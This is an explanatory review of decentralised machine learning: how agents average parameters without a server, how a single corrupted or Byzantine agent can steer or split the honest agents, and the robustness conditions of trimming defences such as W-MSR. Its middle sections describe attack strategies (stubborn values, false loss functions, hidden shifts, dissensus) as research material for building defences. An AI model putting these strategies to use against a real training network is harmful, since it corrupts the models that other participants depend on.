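# Malicious and corrupted agents in decentralised learning, and reduced collaboration as a defence

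## How agents train models together without a server

In decentralised learning, many agents train machine-learning models by exchanging model parameters directly with their neighbours in a network, without a central server. An agent is any device that holds data and can compute, such as a robot, a car, a sensor or a wind turbine controller. Each agent combines the parameters it receives with its own, so an agent that sends false or poor parameters, because of an attack, a fault or bad data, can degrade the models of all the others. Existing defences discard suspicious messages, limit their effect or score the neighbours that send them. Another proposal is for agents to rely on one another less, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they gain from collaborating.

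### The problem the agents share

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means choosing the parameters that make the model's errors on some data small, and a loss function adds those errors up. Write xᵢ for the parameters that agent i holds and fᵢ(xᵢ) for their loss on that agent's own data. Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, state the shared problem for N agents as follows:

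minimise f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N), subject to xᵢ = xⱼ for every pair of agents i and j.

The sum includes every agent's data, and the constraint requires the whole network to use a single model. Without the constraint, the problem would split into N separate problems, and the agents would have no reason to communicate.

Agents train together under the constraint because one agent usually has too little data. A model fitted to a small sample also fits the random variation in that sample, so it does badly on new cases. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) gives an error on the order of 1/√N for a model that one agent learns alone from N samples, and as low as the order of 1/√(MN) for a model that M agents with N samples each learn together. For 20 agents with 2,000 samples each, that would cut the error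 by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The calculation assumes that all the samples come from the same distribution, which is often untrue in practice.

Pooling the raw data would bring the same gain, but privacy concerns and the communication required often rule it out, so the agents send parameters instead. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013) note in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent* that this protects privacy only partly, because neighbours may be able to reconstruct some information about an agent's loss function from the messages they receive.

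### One round of decentralised gradient descent

The standard method, which Yuan and colleagues analyse, is decentralised gradient descent. For all agents at once, one round reads

x(k+1) = W x(k) − α∇f(x(k)).

k counts the rounds, and x(k) stacks the parameters of all the agents. W is the table of mixing weights, which set how much each agent's parameters count in a neighbour's average. The gradient ∇f gives the direction in which each agent's loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss, and the step size α sets how far each agent moves.

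In a simple example, agent A has three neighbours, B, C and D, and the model has a single parameter, x. A's current value of x is 2.0, B's is 4.0, C's is 3.0 and D's is 6.0. A's loss on its own data is ½(x − 1)², which is smallest at x = 1.0 and has gradient x − 1.

A common way to set the mixing weights is the Metropolis rule, which Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017) describe in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*. Each agent tells its neighbours its degree, which is the number of its neighbours plus one for itself. The weight on a link is 1 divided by the larger of the two degrees at its ends. If A has degree 4 and its neighbours B, C and D have degrees 3, 4 and 5, then A gives B and C a weight of 0.25 each and D a weight of 0.2, and keeps the remaining 0.3 for itself.

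1. A computes its gradient at the value it now holds: 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0.
2. A averages: 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 3.55.
3. A takes its gradient step from that average. With α = 0.1 it arrives at 3.55 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 3.45.

B, C and D simultaneously do the same with their own neighbours. On its own, A would have moved from 2.0 to 1.9, towards the value that best fits its data, but averaging with its neighbours brought it to 3.45. The example deliberately gives the agents unequal values. If all four had held the same value, averaging would have changed nothing, and they would have diverged only because their gradients differed.

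Under the Metropolis rule, both ends of a link compute the same weight, so the columns of W sum to 1 as well as the rows (such a table is called doubly stochastic). Each update is a weighted average because the rows sum to 1. Since the columns do too, every agent's value carries the same total weight across the network, and averaging never shifts the network's mean.

### Gossip, consensus and how well knit the network is

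Without the gradient step, the agents only average repeatedly, which researchers call gossip. Suppose three agents stand in a line, with each end linked only to the middle, and hold 0, 3 and 9. The Metropolis rule gives each link a weight of 1/3. The agents hold 1, 4 and 7 after one round, 2, 4 and 6 after two, and about 2.7, 4 and 5.3 after three. The values approach 4, the mean of the starting values, even though the two end agents never exchange values directly. Consensus is the state in which all honest agents, those that follow the agreed algorithm, hold the same parameters.

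Nedić and colleagues show that gossip converges at a geometric rate if the network stays connected over time, the nonzero weights do not shrink towards zero, and every agent keeps some weight on its own value. Without the last condition, two agents could each adopt the other's value outright and swap the same two numbers forever. If W is also doubly stochastic, the agents converge to the exact mean.

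How fast the agents converge depends on how the network is connected, which is usually measured by its algebraic connectivity. This comes from the Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of linked agents. Its eigenvalues give the speeds at which different patterns of disagreement fade. The smallest is always 0 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The second-smallest, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity and corresponds to the pattern that fades slowest. In the line of three, this is the pattern that remained after the first round, with one end's value above the middle agent's and the other's below.

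Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the gossip update with a communication step size η. They give the standard bound that, if η is not too large, the squared distance from the mean is multiplied each round by at most 1 − ημ₂. For the line, μ₂ = 1 and η = 1/3, so this guaranteed factor is 2/3. The actual factor is 4/9 from the second round on, because the distances themselves are multiplied by 2/3. Adding the missing link between the two ends raises μ₂ to 3 and lowers the guaranteed factor to 0, so the agents agree on 4 after one round. Removing one of the original links instead lowers μ₂ to 0 and splits the network into two parts, which can then agree only by chance.

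For averaging in continuous time, *Optimization of convergence rate via algebraic connectivity* (2019) derives the same quantity as a lower bound on the expected rate of convergence. *Stochastic versus deterministic consensus dynamics on graphs* (2019) finds that connectivity alone determines the rate in the deterministic model, but in a stochastic version the rate also depends on the number of agents and convergence is much slower.

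In large networks, the number of rounds needed depends heavily on how the agents are linked. Nedić and colleagues tabulate how this number grows with the number of agents, n, when Metropolis weights are halved. On a line it grows as n², so ten times the agents need about a hundred times the rounds. On a square grid it grows on the order of n log n. A star, in which every other agent links to one hub, is as slow as a line even though no two agents are more than two links apart, because the weighting rule gives every link a tiny weight when the hub has many links. On expander graphs, which have few links but no bottlenecks, the number of rounds does not grow with n.

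### What a server would do instead

In federated learning, which is better known, a server does the averaging. It sends the current model to every agent, each agent refines the model on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results and starts again. Each agent is linked only to the server, forming a star network, but Ballotta and colleagues point out that this behaves as if every agent were linked to every other, because the server passes on the combined contribution of all. One round therefore produces the average that gossip on a sparse network needs many rounds to approximate.

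Relying on a server makes the system depend on one machine. Nedić and colleagues list the drawbacks: the server's bandwidth limits how many agents can take part, its failure stops the whole system, and some agents with low-power radios may be out of its range. If every agent instead exchanges messages with every other, no single machine is essential, but traffic grows with the square of the number of agents. In decentralised learning, agents exchange messages only with their neighbours, so each works from a partial average. Yang and colleagues judge that protecting against false messages is generally harder in a decentralised network because no agent sees the full set of messages, which a server could compare.

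Researchers use "distributed" and "decentralised" inconsistently. Yang and colleagues use "distributed" for systems with a server and "decentralised" for those without, but report that other writers use the two words interchangeably or with the meanings swapped. Ballotta and colleagues, for instance, call their serverless setting distributed learning.

### When the agents' data differ

Often no single model is right for every agent, although solving the shared problem produces only one. Ballotta and colleagues give the example of industrial firms that jointly train a model to predict when machines need maintenance, though each firm runs different machines. Heterogeneity is the extent to which honest agents' data, and hence their best models, differ.

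Heterogeneity also keeps decentralised gradient descent from reaching its target exactly. Suppose two agents average with equal weights and have losses of the same form as A's, but one agent's data fit 1 best and the other's fit 5 best. The best shared value is 3. If both agents held 3, averaging would leave them there, but their gradient steps would move one down and the other up. With α = 0.1 they settle at about 2.82 and 3.18, each shifted from 3 towards the value that best fits its own data. If both agents' data fitted 3 best, both would settle at exactly 3.

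Yuan and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap between any agent and the network's mean is at most αD/(1 − β), where D is an upper limit on the size of the gradients and β is the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. On the line of three, β is 2/3, and adding the third link reduces it to 0, so for the same gradients the bound is three times as large on the line. Their proof requires convex losses, which have a single valley. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) finds the same dependence on step size and network for losses with many valleys, the kind that neural networks have. A smaller α narrows the gap but slows the training. *EXTRA* (2014) notes that with a fixed step size the method is fast but stalls near the solution, while with a shrinking one it reaches the solution slowly.

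Whether the remaining gap is a defect depends on which kind of accuracy matters. Local accuracy is a model's accuracy on its own agent's data distribution, and global accuracy is its accuracy on the data of all agents. An agent whose data contains only five of the ten handwritten digits could classify all its own images correctly and still fail on about half the images in the network.

Ballotta and colleagues measured both on a synthetic two-class classification task, with data that differed between agents. They compared decentralised gradient descent with exact diffusion, which removes the remaining gap and brings all agents to the same model.

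| Method | Global accuracy, mean | Local accuracy, mean | Local accuracy, worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diffusion | 93.4% | 93.4% | 64% |
| Decentralised gradient descent | 87.6% | 97.4% | 84% |

Exact consensus gave the better model for the network as a whole, but a poor one for at least one agent. The inexact method was about six points less accurate globally and four points more accurate locally, and it did far better for the worst-served agent. This was one small experiment, and the trade-off resulted from the step size and the network, not from a deliberate choice. Methods designed to let each agent keep a model fitted to its own data are called personalisation.

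### Coupling

Coupling is how strongly an agent's model depends on what its neighbours send. In a single round, the weights measure this dependence. Agent A above would have ended the round 0.2 higher if D had sent 7.0 instead of 6.0, and A's three neighbours together have a weight of 0.7. Over many rounds, A also comes to depend on agents beyond its neighbours, because B's next message to A includes the effect of what B's other neighbours sent to B, including any false values. Under pure gossip with doubly stochastic weights, every agent's starting value ends up counting for 1/n in every agent's final value, however many links lie between them.

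Full collaboration here means decentralised gradient descent as described, with nothing added to hold an agent to its own model, although each agent's gradient still comes from its own data alone. In purely local training, every agent ignores its neighbours and follows x(k+1) = x(k) − α∇f(x(k)). Agent A ends the round at 3.45 with full collaboration and at 1.9 with local training. Ballotta and colleagues connect these two extremes with an anchoring weight λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of an agent's update that comes from its own local model. The agent collaborates fully at λ = 0. At λ = 1 no neighbour can mislead it, but it has only its own small sample to learn from.

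## How one corrupted agent misleads the rest

An agent that receives a strange message usually cannot tell why its neighbour sent it. Suppose ten agents measure the same quantity and want its average. Nine report values between −1.5 and 1.5, and the tenth reports 3. The tenth agent counts as corrupted if its report misleads the others, whatever the reason it sent 3, but how they should respond depends on that reason.

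### What may lie behind a misleading message

The tenth agent may be malicious, meaning it sends false messages on purpose. Researchers usually study the most dangerous kind, called Byzantine after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that Byzantine agents can send anything, collude with one another and know the data and models of all honest agents, but cannot change what honest agents store or tamper with messages between them. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) also lets the attacker choose which agents to corrupt after seeing the whole network and every loss function. It reserves the word Byzantine for agents that can send different values to different neighbours. This is possible over separate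 wires, but not by radio broadcast, where everyone in range receives the same value.

Few real attackers know this much, but the model is useful because a guarantee that holds against a Byzantine agent also holds against less capable attackers and accidental faults.

A faulty agent departs from the algorithm by accident, for instance because its sensor is stuck at 3. *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2024) uses one formula for both faults and simple attacks: the agent sends its observation plus a constant bias and noise that changes every round. The formula doesn't cover attackers who adapt to what the other agents do.

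An honest agent with poor data misleads its neighbours even though it follows the algorithm exactly. Its instrument may read 3 units too high, or someone may have mislabelled its training images. An honest agent with unusual data has measured correctly, but under conditions the others have not met, so its neighbours lose information if they ignore it.

He and colleagues built a test case in which that loss would be severe. One group of agents holds images of the digits 0 to 4, another holds 5 to 9, and a single link joins the two groups. The agent at each end of the link receives many similar messages from its own group and one very different message from the other. That message looks like an outlier, but it is its group's only source of information about the other five digits.

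### Nine honest agents and one that never moves

In the ten-agent example, the nine honest agents hold −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, so their mean is 0. The tenth reports 3 in every round. Every agent is linked to every other, and each honest agent replaces its value with the plain average of its nine neighbours' values, excluding its own. For now there are no gradient steps.

The agent at −1.5 receives eight honest values, which add up to 1.5, and one 3. It moves to (1.5 + 3)/9 = 0.5. The agent at 1.5 moves to (−1.5 + 3)/9, or about 0.17. If m(k) is the mean of the nine honest agents after k rounds, then

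m(k+1) = (8m(k) + 3)/9, or equivalently 3 − m(k+1) = (8/9)(3 − m(k)).

The distance between the honest mean and 3 shrinks by a factor of 8/9 each round, so it halves in about six rounds.

| Round | Honest mean | Gap between highest and lowest honest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1.52 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 2.72 | below 0.001 |

The differences between the honest agents shrink by a factor of nine each round, so the agents agree with one another long before they reach 3. After two rounds they hold nearly the same value, and from then on they move towards 3 together. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the value is right.

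If the tenth agent had started at 3 but followed the algorithm, all ten would have ended at 0.3, the mean of their starting values. The result differs because an agent that never moves gives its neighbours no weight, so the columns of the mixing matrix W no longer all sum to 1. Each honest agent's column sums to 8/9, and the tenth agent's sums to 2. In each round, the honest starting values lose a ninth of their remaining weight in the honest mean, and the tenth agent's value gains it.

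Giving more weight to their own current values only delays the honest agents' move to 3. If each kept half its current value and took the other half from its neighbours, the distance to 3 would halve in about twelve rounds instead of six. The group would still end at 3, because each agent's current value already reflects what the tenth agent sent earlier. Adding honest agents also only delays the outcome. With 99 of them, all linked, the distance halves in about 68 rounds. The size of the false value doesn't affect the speed. If the tenth agent reported 300, the honest agents would cover half the distance to 300 in the same six rounds.

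### Agents that never move decide the outcome

The same thing happens in any network where the honest agents only average. Let x(k) hold the honest agents' values after k rounds and s the fixed values of the agents that never move, which the literature calls stubborn. Split the honest agents' mixing weights into those they give to one another, W_H, and those they give to the stubborn agents, W_S. One round is then

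x(k+1) = W_H x(k) + W_S s.

If every honest agent can be reached from a stubborn agent through a chain of links, weight shifts from the honest agents' values to the stubborn agents' values every few rounds, and the powers of W_H shrink to zero. The honest agents' starting values are multiplied by these powers, so their influence disappears. The honest agents' values converge to (I − W_H)⁻¹ W_S s, where I is the identity matrix. Each of these values is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' values and does not depend on the honest agents' observations.

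A single stubborn agent, one that never changes its value, draws all the others to that value, but if there are several, the honest agents may never agree. Suppose four agents stand in a line, the two ends are stuck at 0 and 9, and each middle agent repeatedly averages its two neighbours' values. The middle agents settle at 3 and 6 whatever they started with. He and colleagues point out that the influence of corrupted agents depends on the weight that honest agents give them. One well-connected corrupted agent can therefore outweigh many with weak links, so the share of corrupted agents in the network is an incomplete guide to their influence.

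In training, each honest agent's gradient steps also pull it back towards its own best value. But Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if the step sizes shrink to zero over time, a single agent that keeps its value fixed still draws all the others to that value. The step sizes must shrink in this way for decentralised gradient descent to reach the exact solution.

With a fixed step size α, the honest agents' own losses continue to influence them, so they settle only part of the way to the attacker's value. If each of the nine honest agents has the loss ½(x − θ)², where θ is its observation, and the tenth agent reports 3 as before, the honest mean settles at about 1.58 with α = 0.1 and about 2.75 with α = 0.01. A smaller step size therefore brings the honest agents closer to the attacker's value, although it helps when all agents are honest.

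A stubborn agent needs time to mislead the others, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a single node can also alter any honest agent's model quickly and by any amount it chooses. In their system, each agent averages its model with its neighbours' models, weighting them all equally, and then takes a gradient step. To shift an agent several links away, the attacker finds the shortest path to it and multiplies the desired shift by each agent's number of neighbours plus one, for every agent on that path. It adds the result to its own message, and the shift arrives after as many rounds as there are links on the path.

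The multiplication offsets the dilution at each step. If every agent on the path has four neighbours, an attacker must send a message that is off by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to shift a model three links away by 1. Distance therefore does not protect an agent under plain averaging, but it forces an attacker who wants a quick effect to send a conspicuous message. The theorem describes the target's model only at the moment the shift arrives. Later rounds of averaging and training dilute the shift unless the attacker keeps sending corrupted messages.

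### Why watching the neighbours is not enough

Both of these attacks look easy to detect, because an agent that repeats the same number while all the others move stands out, as does a message 125 units from the rest. Sundaram and Gharesifard accept that a suitable mechanism could detect an agent that never moves, but they show that a careful attacker can avoid detection by following the algorithm faithfully with a false loss function.

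Suppose the ten agents train with a method that finds the exact solution, which for the losses above is the mean of the ten observations. The nine honest observations add up to 0, and the attacker wants everyone to end at 3, so it pretends that its own observation is 30. From then on it computes every gradient and every average correctly. The method works as designed and brings all ten agents to 30/10 = 3.

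The general proof works the same way. The attacker invents a loss whose gradient at its target value cancels the sum of the other agents' gradients there. The total gradient is then zero, so the target becomes the minimum. An honest agent could have had that loss, so no test of behaviour can tell the attacker from an honest agent. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) explains that this is because each loss function is known only to its own agent.

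It follows that a single corrupted agent can steer any method that always finds the exact solution when every agent is honest. Any defence against false messages must therefore give up some accuracy even when no attacker is present.

The unavoidable harm depends on what the agents know about one another's data, and it grows with how much the honest agents' data may differ. The theorem allows the losses to be any convex functions with bounded slopes. The squared losses in the example meet this condition only if they become linear far from their minima. If all ten agents knew that no genuine observation lies above 2, a claim of 30 would expose the attacker. Its largest credible claim would be 2, which would move the result only from 0 to 0.2.

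The theorem concerns exact methods, but the shape of the network can defeat any method. He and colleagues consider two groups of honest agents, A and B, with dense links inside each group. One link joins the groups, and one Byzantine agent has a link to each of them. Everyone in A holds 0, and the agents want the honest average. There are two possibilities:

- Everyone in B also holds 0, and the Byzantine agent imitates a group like B in which everyone holds 1. The correct average is 0.
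- Everyone in B holds 1, and the Byzantine agent imitates a group like B in which everyone holds 0. The correct average is 0.5.

In both cases, the agents in A see the same two links to the outside, one leading to a group at 0 and the other to a group at 1. They must therefore give the same answer in both, so in at least one case they are wrong by 0.25 or more. The attacker needs only two links, however large the two groups are. The argument depends on the bottleneck between the groups, because with many links between A and B the attacker could not imitate B so easily.

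### How attackers choose their messages

Most published attacks fall into a few types, which differ in how much the attacker must know and how easily its neighbours could notice the attack.

The simplest attack is to send random noise. In the version that Guo and colleagues test, the attacker broadcasts parameters drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which requires no knowledge of the other agents. Large noise is easy to spot, and some of it cancels out over many rounds, so a subtler attacker trains normally and adds noise in proportion to its true parameters.

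Guo and colleagues use a bit-flip attack, in which the attacker sends its parameters with the opposite sign. In label flipping, the attacker trains properly on data with the wrong labels, so it looks exactly like an honest agent with poor data. Inner-product manipulation targets the average. The attacker estimates the direction in which the honest agents are moving and sends an update the other way, so that the average update increases the loss or barely changes the model. If nine honest agents start from the same point and make the same update, a tenth agent can cancel all their progress by moving nine times as far in the opposite direction.

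Hidden shifts are harder to catch because each message stays within the honest agents' normal spread. One such attack, which He and colleagues test, is called "a little is enough". In the ten-agent example, the standard deviation of the honest values is 1. If the tenth agent reports 1 in the first round, it matches two honest agents exactly but still raises the honest mean by 0.11. In pure averaging, it cannot push the mean much further without being noticed, because the spread of the honest values shrinks ninefold each round. If it always stays one standard deviation above the honest mean, it never raises that mean by more than 0.125 in total.

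During training, the honest agents move apart again every round because they have different data and draw different random samples, so the attacker always has a new spread to hide in. The most advanced attacks of the time, according to He and colleagues, use this variation and build up a bias over many rounds. Hiding is easier in large models. An attacker can shift each of a million parameters by one standard deviation and be no farther from the honest mean than a typical honest agent is. The honest agents' deviations point in many directions and largely cancel, while those of colluding attackers all point the same way. Guo and colleagues add that two models can be close together and still perform very differently.

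The last family of attacks tries to stop the honest agents from agreeing, whatever values they hold. He et al. call their version the dissensus attack. In the earlier example of one training round, agent A holds 2.0 and gives a weight of 0.25 to B at 4.0, 0.25 to C at 3.0 and 0.2 to D. Together B and C pull A upwards by 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.75. If D sends −1.75, it pulls A down by 0.2 × 3.75, which is also 0.75, so A stays at 2.0 despite the messages from B and C. A lower value from D would move A away from B and C.

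To do this to several neighbours at once, D must know what each of them receives from the others and send each a different message. The full attack therefore requires a Byzantine agent with a separate link to each neighbour. It does the most damage where only a few links connect parts of the network. The later spectral heterogeneity attack of Gaucher and colleagues uses the network's Laplacian to exploit the same weakness.

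### Why the more exact method suffered more

Messages can do serious damage even when nobody chose their contents. Ballotta and colleagues repeated their 2025 comparison of exact diffusion and decentralised gradient descent, with ten agents in a ring and the same two-class task, but added independent Gaussian noise (mean 0, variance 2) to the algorithms' updates. They also tested adapt-then-combine, a variant of decentralised gradient descent in which each agent takes its gradient step before averaging.

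| Method | Mean global accuracy, no noise | Mean global accuracy, noise | Worst agent's local accuracy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diffusion | 93.4% | 50.6% | 2% |
| Adapt-then-combine | 89.1% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Decentralised gradient descent | 87.6% | 67.4% | 40% |

The noise reversed the order of the three methods in global accuracy. Exact diffusion went from best to worst, losing about 43 points, which left it no better than guessing between two equally common classes. Decentralised gradient descent lost about 20 points. The noise had no target and did not depend on what the agents held, so the test measures sensitivity to random error on one small synthetic task. A deliberate attack could rank the methods differently.

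The likely reason for the difference is memory. Ballotta and colleagues class exact diffusion as a gradient-tracking method. In such methods, agents correct for the differences between their data by estimating the average gradient of the whole network. In the common form, each agent keeps a second variable, y, for this purpose. Each round it averages its neighbours' y values and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round:

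y(k+1) = C y(k) + ∇f(x(k+1)) − ∇f(x(k)).

C is a table of weights whose columns sum to 1, so averaging leaves the network's mean of y unchanged. If y starts at the agents' first gradients, adding the changes in their gradients keeps the mean of y equal to the mean gradient.

The mean of y equals the mean gradient only if the messages are exact. *Distributed Dual Gradient Tracking for Economic Dispatch in Power Systems* (2021) adds noise to the messages and follows it through the same sum. The mean of y becomes the mean gradient plus the mean of the noise accumulated over all rounds so far. Nothing removes the old errors, because each round adds only the latest change in the gradient. If the errors are independent, their combined variance after 100 rounds is 100 times that of a single round. *A Robust Gradient Tracking Method for Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2020) finds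 that this variance grows without limit.

Decentralised gradient descent computes a new gradient each round and keeps no running total. If an error pushes the agents away from the solution, the next gradients pull them back. With the squared losses used earlier and α = 0.1, a single error in the network's mean shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 12% remains after twenty rounds. New errors keep arriving, but their combined variance levels off at about five times the variance of one round's errors. The pull towards each agent's own data, which keeps the method from reaching the solution exactly, also limits the effect of noise.

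Both derivations are for methods with an explicit tracking variable. Exact diffusion carries its correction from round to round in a different form, so the derivations make the explanation plausible for the test by Ballotta and colleagues but do not prove it.

The 2020 paper keeps old errors from accumulating by redesigning the exchange so that agents track the running sum of past gradients and take the difference between successive sums. *Efficient Gradient Tracking Algorithms for Distributed Optimization Problems with Inexact Communication* (2025) still lists noise accumulation as a problem that variants of gradient tracking inherit from the conventional method, and credits this redesign with handling it. The redesign addresses random noise, but an agent that lies about its loss function can still steer the result, because Sundaram and Gharesifard's argument applies to any method that finds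 the exact solution when every agent is honest.

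## Discarding outlying messages

In the ten-agent example, the attacker reported 3 although no honest agent held more than 1.5. The simplest defence is to leave extreme values out of the average. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without the 3 and the −1.5, the other eight values average 0.19, compared with a plain average of 0.3 for all ten. The gain is small here, but if the attacker reports 300, the plain average rises to 30 and the trimmed mean stays at 0.19. The median, the midpoint of the sorted values, is 0.25 in both cases.

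The trimmed mean differs from the honest mean of 0 because it drops an honest −1.5 along with the false value. It is a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the plain average and bounds the effect of a limited number of false inputs. Its breakdown point is the number of malicious agents beyond which it gives no guarantee. If the agent at 1.5 also turned malicious and reported 300, dropping one value at each end would leave one 300 in the average and give a result of 37.5.

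### The W-MSR rule

Without a server, each agent has to trim for itself, and it sees only its neighbours' values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, describe a rule for this called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). It extends older rules that researchers had studied mainly for networks in which every agent has a link to every other. F is the largest number of corrupted neighbours that an agent should be able to withstand. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

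1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest. If there are fewer than F, it discards them all.
3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

An agent never discards its own value, which is the only one it knows to be genuine. Under some of the older rules, an agent could discard its own value.

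In the ten-agent example with F = 1, the honest agent at −1.5 discards the attacker's 3 and has no lower value than its own to discard, so it averages all nine honest values and moves to 0. Each of the other eight honest agents discards both the 3 and the −1.5 and moves to 0.19. These eight then stay there, and the ninth approaches them. Under plain averaging, the same attacker drew all the honest agents to 3.

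The honest agents never leave the range of their own values, whatever the network looks like. If a false value is higher than every honest value an agent sees, including its own, it is among the F highest and the agent discards it. The same holds for a false value lower than every honest one. Every average therefore uses only numbers between the lowest and the highest honest value.

LeBlanc and colleagues simulated this in 2013 with 14 agents whose values started between 0 and 1. The agent with the most links had turned malicious. With plain averaging, it pulled the honest agents' values out of that range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the honest agents agreed on a value within the range. They still agreed, but more slowly, when about half the links failed at random in nine of every ten rounds.

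### When the honest agents can agree

Agents can stay in range without ever reaching agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest agents in two groups of four, where one group holds 0 and the other holds 1. Each agent is linked to the three others in its own group and to two agents in the other group. With F = 2, each agent sees exactly two values that differ from its own and discards both, so no agent ever changes its value.

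This network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five agents to split it. But W-MSR needs at least one agent with enough neighbours outside its group that some outside values survive the trimming. LeBlanc and colleagues express this as r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-agent network is not 3-robust because every agent has only two neighbours outside its own group of four.

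They prove that W-MSR brings the honest agents to consensus if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F malicious neighbours. If an agent in the group of honest agents with the highest values has 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group, at most F of them are malicious, so at least F + 1 are honest and have lower values. The agent discards at most F values below its own, so at least one honest outside value pulls it down. The same argument applies to the group with the lowest values, and the two extremes approach each other. In general, 2F + 1 cannot be lowered, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which the rule fails.

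The exact condition depends on what the attackers can do. If they are Byzantine, meaning they can send different values to different neighbours, and each honest agent has at most F of them as neighbours, W-MSR succeeds if and only if the network without them is (F + 1)-robust. If the attackers must send everyone the same value, as over radio, and there are at most F of them in total, a weaker requirement called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness is enough. This requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, either every agent in one of the groups has F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 agents across both groups do. F attackers then cannot be all the agents that carry information between the groups.

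The eight-agent network meets this condition for F = 1. If its agents discard only one value at each end, each agent keeps one of the two values from outside its group. The groups then move from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.8 in the first round, and continue towards 0.5.

If all ten agents in the earlier example are linked to each other, these conditions allow for three Byzantine agents, or four attackers that must send everyone the same value. In any fully linked network, the limit is just under a third of the agents for Byzantine agents and just under half for attackers that must send everyone the same value. Networks with fewer links usually tolerate fewer of either kind.

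### What the rule costs

For the (2F + 1)-robustness guarantee, an agent that may have F malicious neighbours needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours in total. A designer who can choose the links can keep their number fairly low. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent is linked to any r existing ones. For F = 1, the designer can start with five fully linked agents, which are 3-robust, and give each newcomer three links. A network of 100 agents then has 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every pair were linked. For F = 5, the same construction starts with 21 fully linked agents and needs 1,079 links.

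At the other extreme, *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) show how to build networks that are as robust as their number of agents allows, using the fewest possible links. These constructions help a designer who can choose the links, as in a wired network, but they are less useful for robots or cars, whose links depend on who is in radio range.

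The condition is hard to check for an existing network. The definition requires checking every pair of separate groups. LeBlanc and colleagues' 14 agents form about 2.4 million such pairs, and 40 agents form about 6 × 10¹⁸. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that verification is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. It therefore looks for arrangements of robots that guarantee robustness without a check. The risk may be smaller in practice than in the worst case. Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that in several common models of large random networks, robustness appears together with ordinary connectivity.

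The agents must also choose F in advance, without knowing how many attackers there are. If F is too low, false values get through. If it is too high, honest agents discard information they need to agree, as the eight agents did with F = 2 and no attacker present. More elaborate methods could protect the same network against two attackers that broadcast, because they require only that at least 2F + 1 agents, here five, must be removed to split the network. But agents using those methods must know the network beyond their neighbours, and the methods tend to require heavy computation. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* describes discarding outliers as a trade-off in which agents do less computation but the network must meet a stronger condition.

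Finally, the honest agents may agree on a value other than their initial average. In the ten-agent example, they settle at 0.19 instead of 0 because eight agents discard messages from the agent at −1.5, while that agent still uses theirs. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, identify this asymmetry as the source of bias in filtering methods generally. The columns of the mixing-weight matrix no longer sum to 1, so each round of averaging can shift the honest agents' mean.

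An attacker can exploit this by staying inside the honest range. LeBlanc and colleagues observe that the attacker in their simulation could bring the others to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and staying there. How far it can move them depends on how the agents are linked. In the fully linked ten-agent network, an attacker that stays at 1 moves the others only to about 0.14.

### Adding gradient steps

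Sundaram and Gharesifard apply the same trimming to training. Each agent discards extreme values as in W-MSR, averages the rest and takes a gradient step from the result. The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If the losses are convex with bounded slopes and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest agents approach consensus, and their values end up between the smallest and the largest of the values that minimise their individual losses. An agent that never moves can therefore no longer pull them to an arbitrary value.

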